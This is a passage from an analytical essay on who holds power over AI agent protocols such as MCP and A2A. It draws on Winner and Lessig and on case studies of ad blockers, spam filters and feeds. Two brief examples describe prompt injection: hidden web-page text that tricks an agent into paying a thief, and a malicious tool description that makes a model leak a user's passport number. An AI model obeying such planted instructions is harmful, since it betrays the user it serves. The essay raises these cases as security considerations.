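| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and public bodies) | Free | No seat and no vote |

The Agentic AI Foundation's Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation limits this tier to eight members, so a ninth company can't buy a guaranteed board seat. According to the foundation's *Governing Board*, Amazon's representative chairs the board, Google's is treasurer, and Shopify's represents the Gold members.

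The eight Platinum members also fill the technical committee, which reviews proposed projects. Each appoints one representative, and anyone may watch the meetings (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). Anthropic's representative chairs the committee and Microsoft's is co-chair.

The board has become slightly broader since Gamba and colleagues criticised it in August 2026 for giving users and the public no formal standing, but no organisation of users has a right to a seat. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation* announced in September that an adviser to the Gates Foundation was joining the board, partly to represent the needs of poorer countries. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported in October that it had 305 members and that Mozilla and the US standards agency NIST had joined as Associates.

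Under MCP's governance rules, two lead maintainers have the final say. They appoint and remove the core maintainers, who steer the specification, and can veto any decision the core maintainers make. MCP kept "full autonomy" over its technical direction after the move, according to the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Gamba and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that membership tier decides the outcome of proposals to change MCP.

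Suppose a consumer group wants every agent to show its user what personal data a tool will receive before sending it. Anyone may submit such a proposal under the procedure that the Model Context Protocol (2025) maintainers introduced, but a maintainer must sponsor it. The Model Context Protocol charter template for working groups lets a group's leader close a proposal that doesn't fit the project's plans, if the leader gives reasons. The consumer group could appeal to the core maintainers, but not to anyone independent of the project.

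The group also could not propose a change to this procedure, because only the lead maintainers can propose amendments to the governance rules. An amendment then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers (currently six of eight, counting the two leads) and from the Linux Foundation's projects company.

The maintainers hold their seats as individuals and keep them if they change jobs. But at least three of the eight work for Anthropic or OpenAI, and OpenAI's Nick Cooper also sits on the foundation's board. A company can therefore gain influence over MCP by employing its maintainers, regardless of the dues it pays. Even if those engineers judge every proposal honestly, they may understand their employer's problems better than those of a small hotel.

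### Why a bad decision may not drive users away

The consumer group could also copy MCP's specification, change it and publish the result, probably under another name, since the open licence lets anyone do this. Getting others to use the new version would be difficult, because a protocol becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. This network effect can produce lock-in, where leaving a standard is harder than staying with it, even though a better one exists.

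Suppose a travel company uses MCP to exchange data with 50 partners, and someone publishes a better protocol. Switching would cost the company £50,000 in rewriting and testing. It would then save £400 a year for each partner that had also switched, or £60,000 over three years if all 50 did. If s is the share of partners that switch, the company's net gain over three years is

gain = £60,000 × s − £50,000

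| Partners that switch | Company's net gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | −£44,000 |
| 50% | −£20,000 |
| 83% | About zero |
| 100% | £10,000 |

The company would be better off if everyone switched, but it loses money by switching unless at least five-sixths of its partners switch too. If the partners face similar costs, nobody wants to go first, and they all stay with the worse protocol.

Now suppose MCP's maintainers add a requirement that costs the company £10,000 over the three years, spread evenly across the partners still using MCP. A complete switch would now save £70,000, so the company would break even if 71% of its partners moved. That is still too many for anyone to go first. Whoever controls a widely used standard can therefore impose some costs on its users without losing them, even though they are legally free to leave.

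Lock-in would be weaker if switching were cheaper. A program that translated between the two protocols might cut the company's cost to £15,000. Without the new requirement, the company would then need only a quarter of its partners to move. Coding agents could also do much of the rewriting. The largest companies have the least trouble switching because they can change what everyone else expects. A small company that moved alone would lose its connections, but if OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all adopted a new protocol, most small companies would probably follow.

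Protocols can last for decades. In an essay on protocols and markets that is mostly optimistic about MCP, O'Reilly gives the example of SMTP, an email protocol that dates from 1982 and has outlasted many competitors.

### How a list of trusted agents becomes a gate

MCP connects an agent to tools, but a purchase may involve several other standards. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of an agent working for a restaurant that urgently needs ingredients. The agent asks suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), and uses MCP to check the restaurant's stock. After it chooses a supplier, the UCP protocol structures the checkout and the AP2 protocol handles the payment.

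Google created A2A, a protocol for connecting AI agents to each other, which joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that such standards could make it easier to combine agents from different providers. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation, which has eight guaranteed board seats, now hosts the leading standards for connecting agents both to tools and to each other.

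Agents that use A2A find each other through "agent cards", which InfoQ (2025) describes as listing an agent's abilities and how to connect to it. A tomato grower can publish a card for its own agent, but a restaurant's agent has to find it. If the restaurant's agent searches only one directory, the directory's operator can cut the grower off from that customer by leaving out its card, and the grower might never learn that it had lost an order.

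Identity raises a similar problem. On the older web, developers usually registered an app with a service before the app could use someone's account there. MCP often connects clients and servers that have no prior relationship, and Nalley writes that criminals can exploit this to trick users into granting access. The maintainers have worked on several remedies, including two that would distribute power in very different ways.

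One remedy lets a client identify itself with a document published at its own web address. A new company needs only a website, though each server still decides whether to trust that address. The other relies on a registry, a central list of clients or servers that others can check. A registry makes impostors easier to spot, but newcomers then depend on its operator, which could charge them for entry.

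Certification could exclude some agents without anyone formally banning them. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn agents not to deal with others that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. This would protect people from careless or criminal agents. But if most agents followed the warnings, a small developer that couldn't afford the certificate would lose its customers even if its agent were safe.

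Chan and colleagues also explain that without some kind of identification, one person can create thousands of false identities and swamp an online vote. An agent's ID could show that a real person is responsible for it without revealing that person's name to everyone. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action. This would keep the user's name from the hotel, though the intermediary would still know which user each agent belonged to.

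An ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, so network effects favour a few large registries. Registries can also make money. O'Reilly recalls that Network Solutions ran the early internet's register of domain names under a US government contract. When the government decided to stop paying, the company planned to give up the register, but then realised how valuable it was, and registering names became a surprisingly large business.

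Several companies are writing rules for payments. Google has UCP for checkout, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed x402 for payments between programs, and Visa has the Trusted Agent Protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide to these standards describes UCP, AP2 and x402 as covering different parts of a purchase, so they don't all compete directly. The Linux Foundation sells tiered memberships in a separate foundation for x402.

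A list of trusted agents would be especially powerful here because someone has to pay for fraud. Suppose a card network promised to cover a shop's fraud losses on orders from agents on its list, but not on orders from other agents. If 2% of unlisted agents' orders were fraudulent and the shop made a 3% profit on each sale, fraud would wipe out about two-thirds of its profit on those agents' orders. Many shops would refuse unlisted agents, even though no rule required them to. The card network would have a sound reason for keeping the list, but the list would also give it a say in who can sell shopping agents.

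### Does an open protocol spread power?

O'Reilly argues that MCP began to make the AI market more like the web, with room for many winners. Chatbot companies had been racing to own the dominant platform, as Microsoft did with Windows, but MCP let a service work with any model that followed the protocol. A two-person company can build one server and offer it to users of ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. A customer unhappy with its model supplier can switch without rebuilding every connection, which weakens the supplier's threat to cut the customer off.

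MCP Apps, the first official extension to MCP, launched in January 2026 and lets a tool display forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote it together, drawing on OpenAI's software and a project by independent developers. Developers can now build one interface for several competing products. But the two companies largely controlled the final version, and a small competitor that wanted something different would have had to persuade them.

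Gamba and colleagues fear that rules written by the largest companies will limit what any agent can do for its user, and that people will come to see those limits as technical facts. This concern is compatible with O'Reilly's optimism, because a common protocol weakens each supplier's hold over its own customers but also lets the suppliers agree on terms that suit them all. Anthropic and Google, for example, compete for subscribers, but neither would gain from a rule that made agents' records readable by outside auditors.

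Older standards bodies have at least stated whose interests come first. Gamba and colleagues cite the Internet Architecture Board, which helps oversee the internet's technical standards and says protocol decisions should favour end users when interests conflict. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages, ranks users above the people who make the pages and the companies that build browsers in its design principles. The Agentic AI Foundation describes its purpose as advancing "the public interest in agentic AI innovation", which doesn't settle whose interests come first when users and companies want different things. Under MCP's governance rules, maintainers are expected to have "a strong bias towards MCP's design philosophy".

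Someone would still have to enforce a commitment to users. Companies employ many of the engineers who write internet and web standards too, and those engineers can disagree about what users need. An extra approval screen could protect the woman in Leeds from a careless booking, or annoy her so much that she clicks through without reading it. But if the maintainers had made such a commitment, the consumer group with the proposal about personal data could at least argue that they were breaking their own rule. At present the group can argue only that they should adopt one, which is partly why Gamba and colleagues want users' representatives to have a formal right to challenge decisions.

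## The argument that infrastructure choices are not neutral

If MCP's maintainers rejected the consumer group's proposal about personal data, they might say that an extra message would slow every agent down. That could be true, and users would still know less about where their data goes. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about whether choices like this are political as well as technical, mostly using examples like bridges, factories and the early internet.

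### Winner's two claims

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) defines politics as the arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. By that definition, a machine can be political even if politicians never discuss it.

Winner's first claim is that a design can settle a dispute. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, whose Chicago factory made harvesting machines, was fighting a union of skilled iron moulders. The factory spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines that unskilled workers could run. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory abandoned them after three years, but by then McCormick had broken the union.

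The essay's most famous example is doubtful, as explained below. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s, had about 200 low bridges built over the parkways of Long Island. Some left only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too little for a twelve-foot bus. Winner, citing Robert Caro's biography of Moses, wrote that Moses wanted to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who normally travelled by public transport, off the parkways and away from his park at Jones Beach.

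Winner's second claim is that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a particular kind of authority. Any country with an atom bomb needs a strict chain of command, because it can't risk anyone using the bomb unpredictably. Solar power is a weaker case, because its supporters said only that it suited local, democratic control, not that it required democracy. Winner thought even its suitability would depend on the equipment people built and the institutions around it.

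A technology may also require certain conditions only inside the system itself. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that a cotton mill needs strict discipline because the workers have to keep pace with the steam engine. Even if Engels was right about the mill, the town outside doesn't need the same discipline. Similarly, someone has to coordinate power, cooling and repairs in a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips. This need for coordination is a good reason to manage the building centrally, but not to let the owner read customers' logs.

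### Code as a kind of regulation

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made a similar argument about software in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argued that people write the online world's code and can write it to protect freedom or to control behaviour, so the online world is not free by nature.

Lessig treated code as a form of "architecture", meaning the physical and technical limits on what people can do. Architecture regulates behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms. One of his examples was America Online (AOL), then a popular internet service. *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000), a critical review of Lessig's book, recounts that each member could use up to five names, which made it easy to go by a pseudonym. But members could speak to at most 23 people at a time, while the company could email everyone. The 23-person limit meant AOL didn't need a rule to prevent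 mass protest meetings.

*Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), a magazine essay, calls the internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, neutral about the data they carry. They move a message without checking what it contains or who sent it. But a protocol that treats all messages alike can still change who has power over whom. TCP/IP made it hard for governments to control what people said online, which helped news get out of East Timor but also made it harder to act against child pornography.

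### Who notices infrastructure

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star explained in *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice* (2002) how closely observing people as they use information systems can reveal hidden layers of control and access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises her earlier work as showing that people rarely notice infrastructure that serves them well, but do notice it when it breaks down or shuts them out. The woman in Leeds probably won't notice an identity check that her agent passes, but a developer whose agent fails it will notice immediately.

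Adan and colleagues applied this idea to the testing of AI models. In a 2025 international exercise on agents, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks about fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself. The study also examined twelve African projects and found that groups that designed a test without controlling the computing, funding or model access it needed had at most partial independence. Twelve projects are too few to establish a general rule, but they show how people can help shape a test and still depend on others to run it.

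### How a choice comes to look technical

Gamba and colleagues use "depoliticization" to mean moving contested questions into technical or expert forms, where people can no longer challenge them together. They took the idea from studies of how governments distance difficult decisions from voters. For example, a government might let a central bank set interest rates and then tell angry borrowers that the experts decided.

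Engineers build a rule into a product or standard, and the organisation responsible presents it as a technical fact or expert consensus. Anyone who objects must first prove that there was a choice. Publishing the documentation doesn't solve this problem, because a manual can accurately list everything an interface allows without mentioning the alternatives its designers rejected or what they stood to gain.

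The MCP project publishes its design discussions, so outsiders can see which alternatives the maintainers considered. The Agentic AI Foundation is not obliged to do the same for its decisions about budgets and membership.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, these ideas support an argument with four premises:

1. Several designs would have worked.
2. The designs differ in who can act, see or refuse.
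3. The people affected had no say, or someone with an interest in the outcome chose.
4. Changing the design becomes more expensive with time.

The conclusion is that the choice distributes power and needs a justification beyond technical merit.

If several designs would have worked, and they give people different powers, then choosing one distributes power, no matter who chooses it or how easy it is to undo. This part of the argument depends only on the premises about alternatives and their effects. The other premises explain why the people affected can fairly demand a justification, and why they should ask for it early.

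### Security and speed are real reasons

Engineers often choose a design because it is safer or faster. If only one design works, as with the atomic bomb's chain of command, they have no choice of design to justify, but people still choose whether to build the technology.

More often, a technical reason rules out some designs and leaves others. For example, hidden text on a web page could trick an agent into paying a thief, which is a strong reason not to let agents pay without any check. But a provider could address this risk by asking the user to approve each payment, setting a spending limit, relying on the bank's checks, or allowing payments only through its own service. The risk of theft doesn't explain why a provider would choose its own service over the other options.

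If one design is clearly the safest, safety may be enough to justify it. But someone has to decide how much freedom to give up for a little more safety, and testing the software can't settle that. Winner worried that arguments from practical necessity tend to crowd out all other reasons, so that workers who ask for a say are told this is "no way to run a railroad".

### Users can switch

Post accepted that code carries values but denied that the public must therefore choose the code collectively. He preferred to let people choose among many competing designs, so that those affected by a design have a say through what they buy. Bookshops, for example, let customers browse without a law requiring it, because customers could otherwise go to another shop.

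His main comparison was with the English language, which shapes how its speakers think and deal with each other. Nobody wants a ministry to plan its grammar. English changes through millions of separate decisions, even though everyone gains from speaking a language that others understand.

This is a good objection to any claim that governments should vote on every protocol, but it works less well as a defence of the protocols agents use today. People can make themselves understood in bad English, but a server may reject a message with one field missing. English also has no lead maintainers who can veto a change. As Gamba and colleagues point out, someone who switches products changes their own situation but not the dominant standard.

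Switching also doesn't help people who aren't the customer. If the woman's agent ignores a small hotel in Lisbon, the owner can't move her to a different agent. Post's objection therefore holds only where designs really compete and the people affected are the ones choosing. It doesn't hold for a shared standard that everyone needs, or for hotels and developers affected by other people's choice of agent.

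### Joerges and the low bridges

Another objection is that law and everyday use matter more than design. Joerges (1999) made this case in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* by re-examining Moses's bridges. American parkways already banned buses and other commercial vehicles, and Joerges found only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Moses could hardly have let buses onto his parkways even if he had wanted to. Engineers told Joerges that it made no sense to build higher bridges, which were expensive, when buses were banned and other transport on Long Island was generally good.

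The parkways were also not the only way to the beaches, since Long Island already had a railway and a fairly dense network of ordinary roads. Caro based his account of why Moses built the bridges low on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who spoke almost half a century after the events. Joerges could find no earlier source.

Joerges called Moses an undemocratic scoundrel and accepted that he had vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, though he thought people could interpret the veto in different ways. In a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges explained that he doubted Winner's claim held for any technical object, and that correcting the history wasn't his main aim. In his view, a bridge's power comes from authorisation, meaning the rules about who may use it and who gets to make those rules, while its shape matters only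 rarely and in trivial ways.

The critics are right that the bridges are poor evidence of a design keeping anyone from the beach, and an argument about AI shouldn't rest on them. McCormick's machines are a better example, because showing that the union was defeated doesn't require guessing what an engineer intended decades earlier.

The wider objection is only partly right. A structure can outlast the rule it was built to fit. If New York had later allowed buses on the parkways, the low bridges would still have stopped them, and raising 200 bridges costs more than repealing a ban. Design and authorisation are also harder to separate in software than in physical structures. When a server rejects an agent's token, its code is applying a rule about who gets access, and whoever controls the code can change that rule.

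But Joerges is right that nobody can tell a design's effects from the design alone. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the agent's browser ran on the user's machine, which mattered because of how the judges read a 1986 law. Under a different law, the same design might have given Perplexity no protection. So the premise about who can act, see or refuse is a claim about a design together with the laws and habits around it.

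### Is software too easy to change?

Winner thought people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. After that, equipment, investment and habit make the choice hard to undo. Software might seem to be an exception, since programmers can change code much faster than builders can change a bridge. For example, MCP's maintainers redesigned a basic part of the protocol less than two years after its release.

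How hard it is to change a piece of infrastructure depends on how many other people have to change too. A company can reverse a default setting in its own app with one update, and waiting often doesn't make this harder. Shared standards get harder to replace as more people build on them. A new format for agents' identities, for example, might require thousands of websites to rewrite their software, and that number would grow every year the old format stayed in use.

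### If everything is political

Almost any design affects someone, so the claim that technology is political can seem too broad to be useful. One answer is to ask how strongly a design affects what people can do. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, describe a scale by the scholar Jenny Davis, who extended Winner's work. It runs from designs that make an action compulsory or impossible to those that merely make it easier or harder. A hotel's website could deal with agents' identities in any of these ways:

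| Davis's term | What the hotel's website does |
|---|---|
| Demand | Takes no booking from an agent without proof of identity |
| Request | Asks for proof but takes the booking anyway |
| Encourage | Gives a discount to agents that identify themselves |
| Allow | Accepts proof of identity but treats every agent the same |
| Discourage | Makes unidentified agents wait longer for each page |
| Refuse | Blocks all agents |

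The same design can also affect people differently. A low bridge blocks buses but not cars, and a 5% discount for identified agents matters more to a family on a tight budget than to a company paying for a business trip. The objection therefore defeats the argument that a design is bad simply because it is political, but not a specific claim about who gains a power, who loses one and how strong the effect is.

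### Not neutral, harmful and deliberate

A design can shift power without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato-harvesting machine that cut costs by $5 to $7 a ton. The machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, though total production rose. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the inventors had not intended to concentrate the industry.

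Showing that the harvester wasn't neutral doesn't establish whether it was harmful. Large growers gained and many farmworkers lost their jobs, so the answer depends on how one weighs those effects and on what else the university could have developed.

Winner's other example of an unintended effect is buildings and buses that disabled people couldn't use. He blamed long neglect more than anyone's intention, but the result was still unjust. A wheelchair ramp isn't neutral either, because it deliberately changes who can enter a building, in this case for the better. Critics of a protocol for agents can therefore ask for a justification without accusing its designers of bad motives, and the designers can't answer the criticism just by proving they meant well.

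### Hosted or local agents

When an agent runs on its provider's servers instead of the user's laptop, the provider can stop it, read its records and decide which outside tools it may contact. There are good technical reasons for hosting. The largest models need more memory than a laptop has, and a hosted agent can keep working after the user closes the laptop. The provider can also fix a security flaw for everyone at once, or spot a criminal running the same scam through hundreds of accounts.

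These are reasons to run the model on the provider's machines, but they don't justify everything that usually comes with hosting. The provider could still let users add any tool after a warning. It could also give them a complete record of the agent's actions, in a form an outside auditor could read. If it does neither, it needs a separate reason.

Running an agent locally isn't neutral either, because it moves power from the provider to the user. Someone with an open-weight model at home can keep their records private and carry on after a provider has banned them. A fraudster can do the same, and their victims lose the protection that a provider's monitoring might have given them. How good this shift is depends partly on how much damage the agent could do.

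### Mandatory identity for agents

A rule that every agent must identify itself lets websites refuse particular agents and trace the people behind them. It also gives whoever issues the IDs a say over who can take part. The technical reasons for the rule are fraud and the ease of creating thousands of fake identities. These are strong reasons to require some kind of ID, but they don't determine how much the ID should reveal.

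Lessig compared two designs for certificates that prove facts about internet users. A driving licence shows a police officer the driver's name, age and address, because a card needs those details to show whose it is. Online, a certificate could prove that someone is over 18 and reveal nothing else, a principle he called "least-revealing-means". Under the other design, "one-card-shows-all", proving one fact reveals everything on the certificate.

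In the Lisbon booking, the hotel mainly needs to know that someone is responsible for the agent and can pay. With the one-card design, every hotel whose prices the agent checked could also learn the woman's name, age and address, which aren't needed to prevent fraud. But a company that profits from personal data would have a reason to prefer the one-card design, and Lessig expected programmers to protect privacy only if customers or the law gave them an incentive.

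Lessig also warned that systems built for commerce could make people easier for governments to control. If every agent's ID included its user's citizenship, a government could order websites to turn away agents working for people from certain countries. Without that information in the ID, the government would first have to get someone to collect it. A narrower rule might require an ID only for payments, allow several issuers, and limit the ID to the information the website needs.

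### An approved list of tools

If an agent can use only tools on an approved list, whoever keeps the list decides what the agent can do and which toolmakers can reach its users. There is a good technical reason for such a list. A malicious tool's description could contain hidden instructions that cause the model to send a user's passport number to a stranger, and few users could spot this themselves.

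A list of banned tools would also give some protection, but it would divide power differently. Suppose there are 10,000 tools, 1% of them malicious, and reviewers can check 5,000 a year, in random order and without mistakes. After a year, 5,000 tools are still unchecked, and 50 of them are malicious. An approved list blocks all 5,000, shutting out 99 honest tools for every malicious one, while a list of banned tools lets them all through.

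That might be justified for tools that can move money, but it is harder to justify for weather forecasts. Real reviewers would also be unlikely to work in random order. They might start with well-known companies and leave small ones waiting longest. If the company that keeps the list also sells tools, it has a reason to review its own first.

Lessig and Post disagreed about a similar list around 2000. A group called MAPS listed internet providers that it accused of helping spammers, and other providers could choose to delete all email to and from those on the list. Lessig objected to "vigilantes" making policy for the network. Post saw them as activists who had competitors and whose list no provider had to use. An approved list that users can turn off or replace is closer to what Post defended than one that a provider builds into a hosted agent. Even with MAPS, though, internet providers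 made the choice, and their customers might never learn which messages had disappeared.

### A choice that is close to neutral

Agents and websites also need to agree on how to write dates. They could write 5 March 2027 as 2027-03-05, or as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, as many computers do. Both work, and free software converts one into the other. Neither format lets anyone see more, do more or refuse anyone. Companies that already use the chosen format save a few hours of work, but that advantage is too small to justify consulting the public.

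The format for names needs more care. If the designers allowed only the 26 letters of the English alphabet, a guest called Łukasz would have to misspell his name, and one called 王芳 couldn't enter hers at all.

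## What happened with ad blockers, spam filters, feeds and robo-advisers

It can take years to see who gains from a technical choice, and AI agents are too new to tell. Gamba and colleagues therefore studied four older technologies that were also presented as acting for their users: ad blockers, spam filters, recommendation feeds like YouTube's, and robo-advisers, which are programs that invest people's savings. They asked whether users kept any influence over what these tools did, and why.

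The case studies cover technologies that had developed differently, from one that volunteers partly controlled to one that platforms had always controlled. Each history draws on published research to examine who made the main decisions, what those people stood to gain and what else they could have done. The case studies also distinguish how well a tool serves each user from whether people can act together to challenge its rules. A spam filter, for example, can work very well even if nobody outside the company that runs it can question what it blocks.

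### Ad blockers

To load a web page, a browser typically requests many items, some from advertisers' servers. An ad blocker is a browser extension, a small program that users add to their browser. It checks each request against a list of rules and cancels those that would load ads or tracking software.

Volunteers wrote the most important filter lists. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, dates EasyList to 2005 and the popular extension Adblock Plus to 2006. Anyone could read EasyList, suggest a change, or copy it and run their own version. By the late 2010s, Adblock Plus had about 100 million users, by one estimate that Gamba and colleagues cite. Publishers were losing money, and some used software to detect ad blockers and turn away visitors who used them.

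In 2011 Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, began letting some ads through by default if they met criteria such as limits on size and animation, and it charged larger advertisers for this. Publishers and advertisers challenged ad blocking in German courts, which ruled that the blocking and the fees were lawful. Users who disliked the arrangement could switch to uBlock Origin, an extension by Raymond Hill that accepted no such payments and let people choose their own filter lists.

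In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, an industry group that Google co-founded with publishers and advertising associations, published its own ad standards. Neither the volunteers behind the lists nor consumer groups had formal representation in the coalition. The standards identify 12 kinds of intrusive ads, based on feedback from more than 66,000 consumers, according to Google's *Building a Better World Wide Web* (2019). Google's browser, Chrome, began enforcing the standards in North America and Europe in 2018 and worldwide in July 2019.

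AdExchanger, a trade publication, reported that a website failed if more than 7.5% of its page views included an ad that broke the standards. A site that failed had 30 days to improve before Chrome blocked all its ads, including those Google had sold. Chrome used EasyList to recognise ads. By January 2019 Google had reviewed millions of sites and filtered ads on fewer than 1% of them, and two-thirds of the publishers that had broken the standards were complying.

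The policy probably spared many people some very annoying ads. But publishers could contest only Google's reviews of their own sites, and Gamba and colleagues found no formal way for outsiders to challenge the standards. Google, the largest seller of the ads in question, now had much of the control over which ones Chrome showed.

### Chrome's new rules for extensions

Google also changed what extensions could do in Chrome. Chrome used to show each request to the ad blocker, whose own code determined whether to cancel it. Under the new system, Manifest V3, the ad blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance and Chrome applies them.

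Google had good reasons to worry about the old interface. In *Improving Security and Privacy for Extensions Users*, Cronin (2019) explained that it passed extensions the full contents of a request, which can include private information such as emails or photos. With the new interface, an extension can block ads without seeing this information. Cronin, who worked on Chrome's extensions team, also wrote that Google was stopping about 1,800 malicious uploads to its extension store each month.

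The digital rights group EFF (2021) replied that under Manifest V3 extensions could no longer use the old interface to block requests but could still use it to watch them, so a malicious extension could keep spying. EFF wanted Google to offer both the old and new interfaces and to more carefully review extensions that used the old one. Security was therefore a good reason to change something, but it didn't require this design.

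Google made some concessions. Its *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* (2024) says an extension could include up to 330,000 built-in rules and add another 30,000 later, and that Chrome would approve safe rule changes within minutes. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Chrome disabled the old extensions for all ordinary users in July 2025 and removed the last of them from its store on 31 August 2026. Microsoft (2026) plans to finish the same change for ordinary users of its Edge browser by the end of the year.

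Mozilla kept the old interface in Firefox alongside the new one, so the full uBlock Origin still works there. Brave, a browser based on the same code as Chrome, has a built-in ad blocker that uses the community lists. But about 65% of desktop internet users have Chrome, according to The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin and every other Manifest V2* (2026).

### How much blocking did people lose?

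Gamba and colleagues cite EFF for their claim that Manifest V3 substantially reduced what ad blockers could do, though they later acknowledge that developers disagree about the practical effect. EFF was arguing against the change before it took effect, and later measurements found much less harm.

For *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt tested old and new versions of four ad blockers, including Adblock Plus and uBlock Origin. They opened 114 websites in several copies of Chrome at once, each with a different ad blocker and one with none. They repeated the experiment ten times and counted the ads and trackers each version blocked. On average, the new versions blocked 0.04 fewer ads and 1.6 more trackers per site than the old ones. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

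The new limit on rules may matter little in ordinary browsing, because earlier research on EasyList found that about 90% of its rules for blocking requests went unused in such browsing. The most visible change was cosmetic, with the new versions more often leaving empty boxes where ads had been. Of 100 pairs of screenshots, 14 showed empty boxes only with the new version and 2 only with the old one.

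However, the researchers used each ad blocker's default settings, looked only at home pages and mostly counted display ads. They also left out sites that tried to defeat ad blockers, where an ad blocker most needs to adapt. Their results are good evidence that a typical user lost little on popular websites, but they don't establish what happens when advertisers try something new.

People who customise their ad blockers probably lost more. The Chrome Web Store page for *uBlock Origin Lite*, which replaces uBlock Origin, describes its capabilities as limited unless users grant it more access to particular sites. In a forum discussion of the Frankfurt study, TinFoilHat (2025) listed missing features, such as importing outside lists and writing one's own rules. The developer has since restored some of these, including custom rules for hiding parts of a page (NewReleases, *uBOLite 2025.804.1931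 safari*). Still, Microsoft overstates the case when it says that ad blockers have moved to the new system "with no loss of customer functionality".

Developers also lost some freedom to invent new defences. For example, a tracker can disguise itself as part of the website a person is visiting. uBlock Origin began unmasking these trackers on Firefox in 2019 because Firefox let extensions look up a tracker's real address. Chrome still didn't allow this at the end of 2021, even under the old system. When advertisers find a new trick, Chrome extension developers may have to wait for Google to act before they can respond.

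uBlock Origin could use the same volunteers' lists in Firefox as in Chrome, so Gamba and colleagues conclude that the browser's interface explains the difference in what users could do with them. This comparison is the study's best evidence that control of infrastructure matters, though it shows a loss of flexibility more clearly than a loss of everyday blocking.

Firefox gives users a real alternative, but few use it. Mozilla's store listed about 10.9 million users for Hill's *uBlock Origin* in August 2026, while the Chrome version had more than 34 million two years earlier. The alternative also depends on Mozilla's continued support for the old interface. In 2021 EFF complained that Mozilla had presented that support as temporary. By August 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Firefox stunts on Edge as Microsoft gears up to neuter adblockers* (2026), Mozilla was promising that Firefox's support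 for uBlock Origin "isn't going anywhere".

### Spam filters

Gamba and colleagues begin the history of spam filtering in the 1990s, when email had no built-in way to check who had sent a message. Volunteers published lists of the internet addresses that spam came from, and anyone running a mail server could use them to reject messages. The MAPS list that Lessig and Post argued about was one of these.

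Spam blocklists could be unfair. Some blocked whole ranges of addresses because of a few spammers, which cut off every customer of an internet provider or even an entire region. But their criteria were fairly open, and senders could ask for removal. People argued about the lists in public forums and in court.

In the mid-2000s, spammers began sending messages from large networks of hijacked home computers, which made lists of bad addresses less effective. Email companies turned to classifiers, programs that learn to recognise spam from examples. A classifier improves with more examples, so Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo had a great advantage over small providers. They kept their data private and didn't tell senders why a particular message hadn't arrived.

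Discussions about how to handle abuse also moved out of public view. The main industry forum, M3AAWG, restricts its membership and doesn't publish its proceedings. According to Gamba and colleagues, the result was that inboxes improved substantially while outsiders lost much of their ability to challenge the filtering criteria in an organised way.

Suppose the hotel in Lisbon sends booking confirmations from its own mail server, and a large email company starts treating them as spam. In 2000 the hotel might have found the server's address on a public blocklist and argued with the people who put it there. Now it may not learn of the problem until guests complain, and it may have no published rule to argue against.

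The gains and losses fell partly on different people. Gmail users get less junk, but small businesses and independent mail operators have more trouble reaching them. Users can lose too, if the spam filter catches a message they need, such as a hotel booking. But most people would probably accept a few missing messages in exchange for a usable inbox, so the history doesn't show that users were worse off overall.

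Better technology also explains the change well. A volunteer checking addresses couldn't keep up with a network of hijacked computers, and publishing a classifier's exact criteria would help spammers get around it. This explains the private data and some of the secrecy, but not why blocked senders can't appeal. An email company could keep its criteria secret and still let an independent reviewer look at a blocked sender's case. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that the history doesn't show whether cleaner inboxes required outsiders to lose the ability to challenge filtering decisions.

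### Feeds and robo-advisers

Recommendation feeds never had an equivalent of EasyList. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by how many people clicked on them and gave more weight to how long people watched. Ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles, so the change may have improved what viewers saw. Longer viewing also let YouTube show more ads. Viewers had no practical way to test a ranking with a different goal, because YouTube held the data and ran the ranking on its own servers.

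A browser extension can hide or reorder the posts in a feed, but it has no access to the ones the platform left out. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Early audits found that platforms had done little to implement this option. In a US case about social media's harm to minors, a court let claims about parental controls and session limits proceed but dismissed all those that sought to change how platforms rank content.

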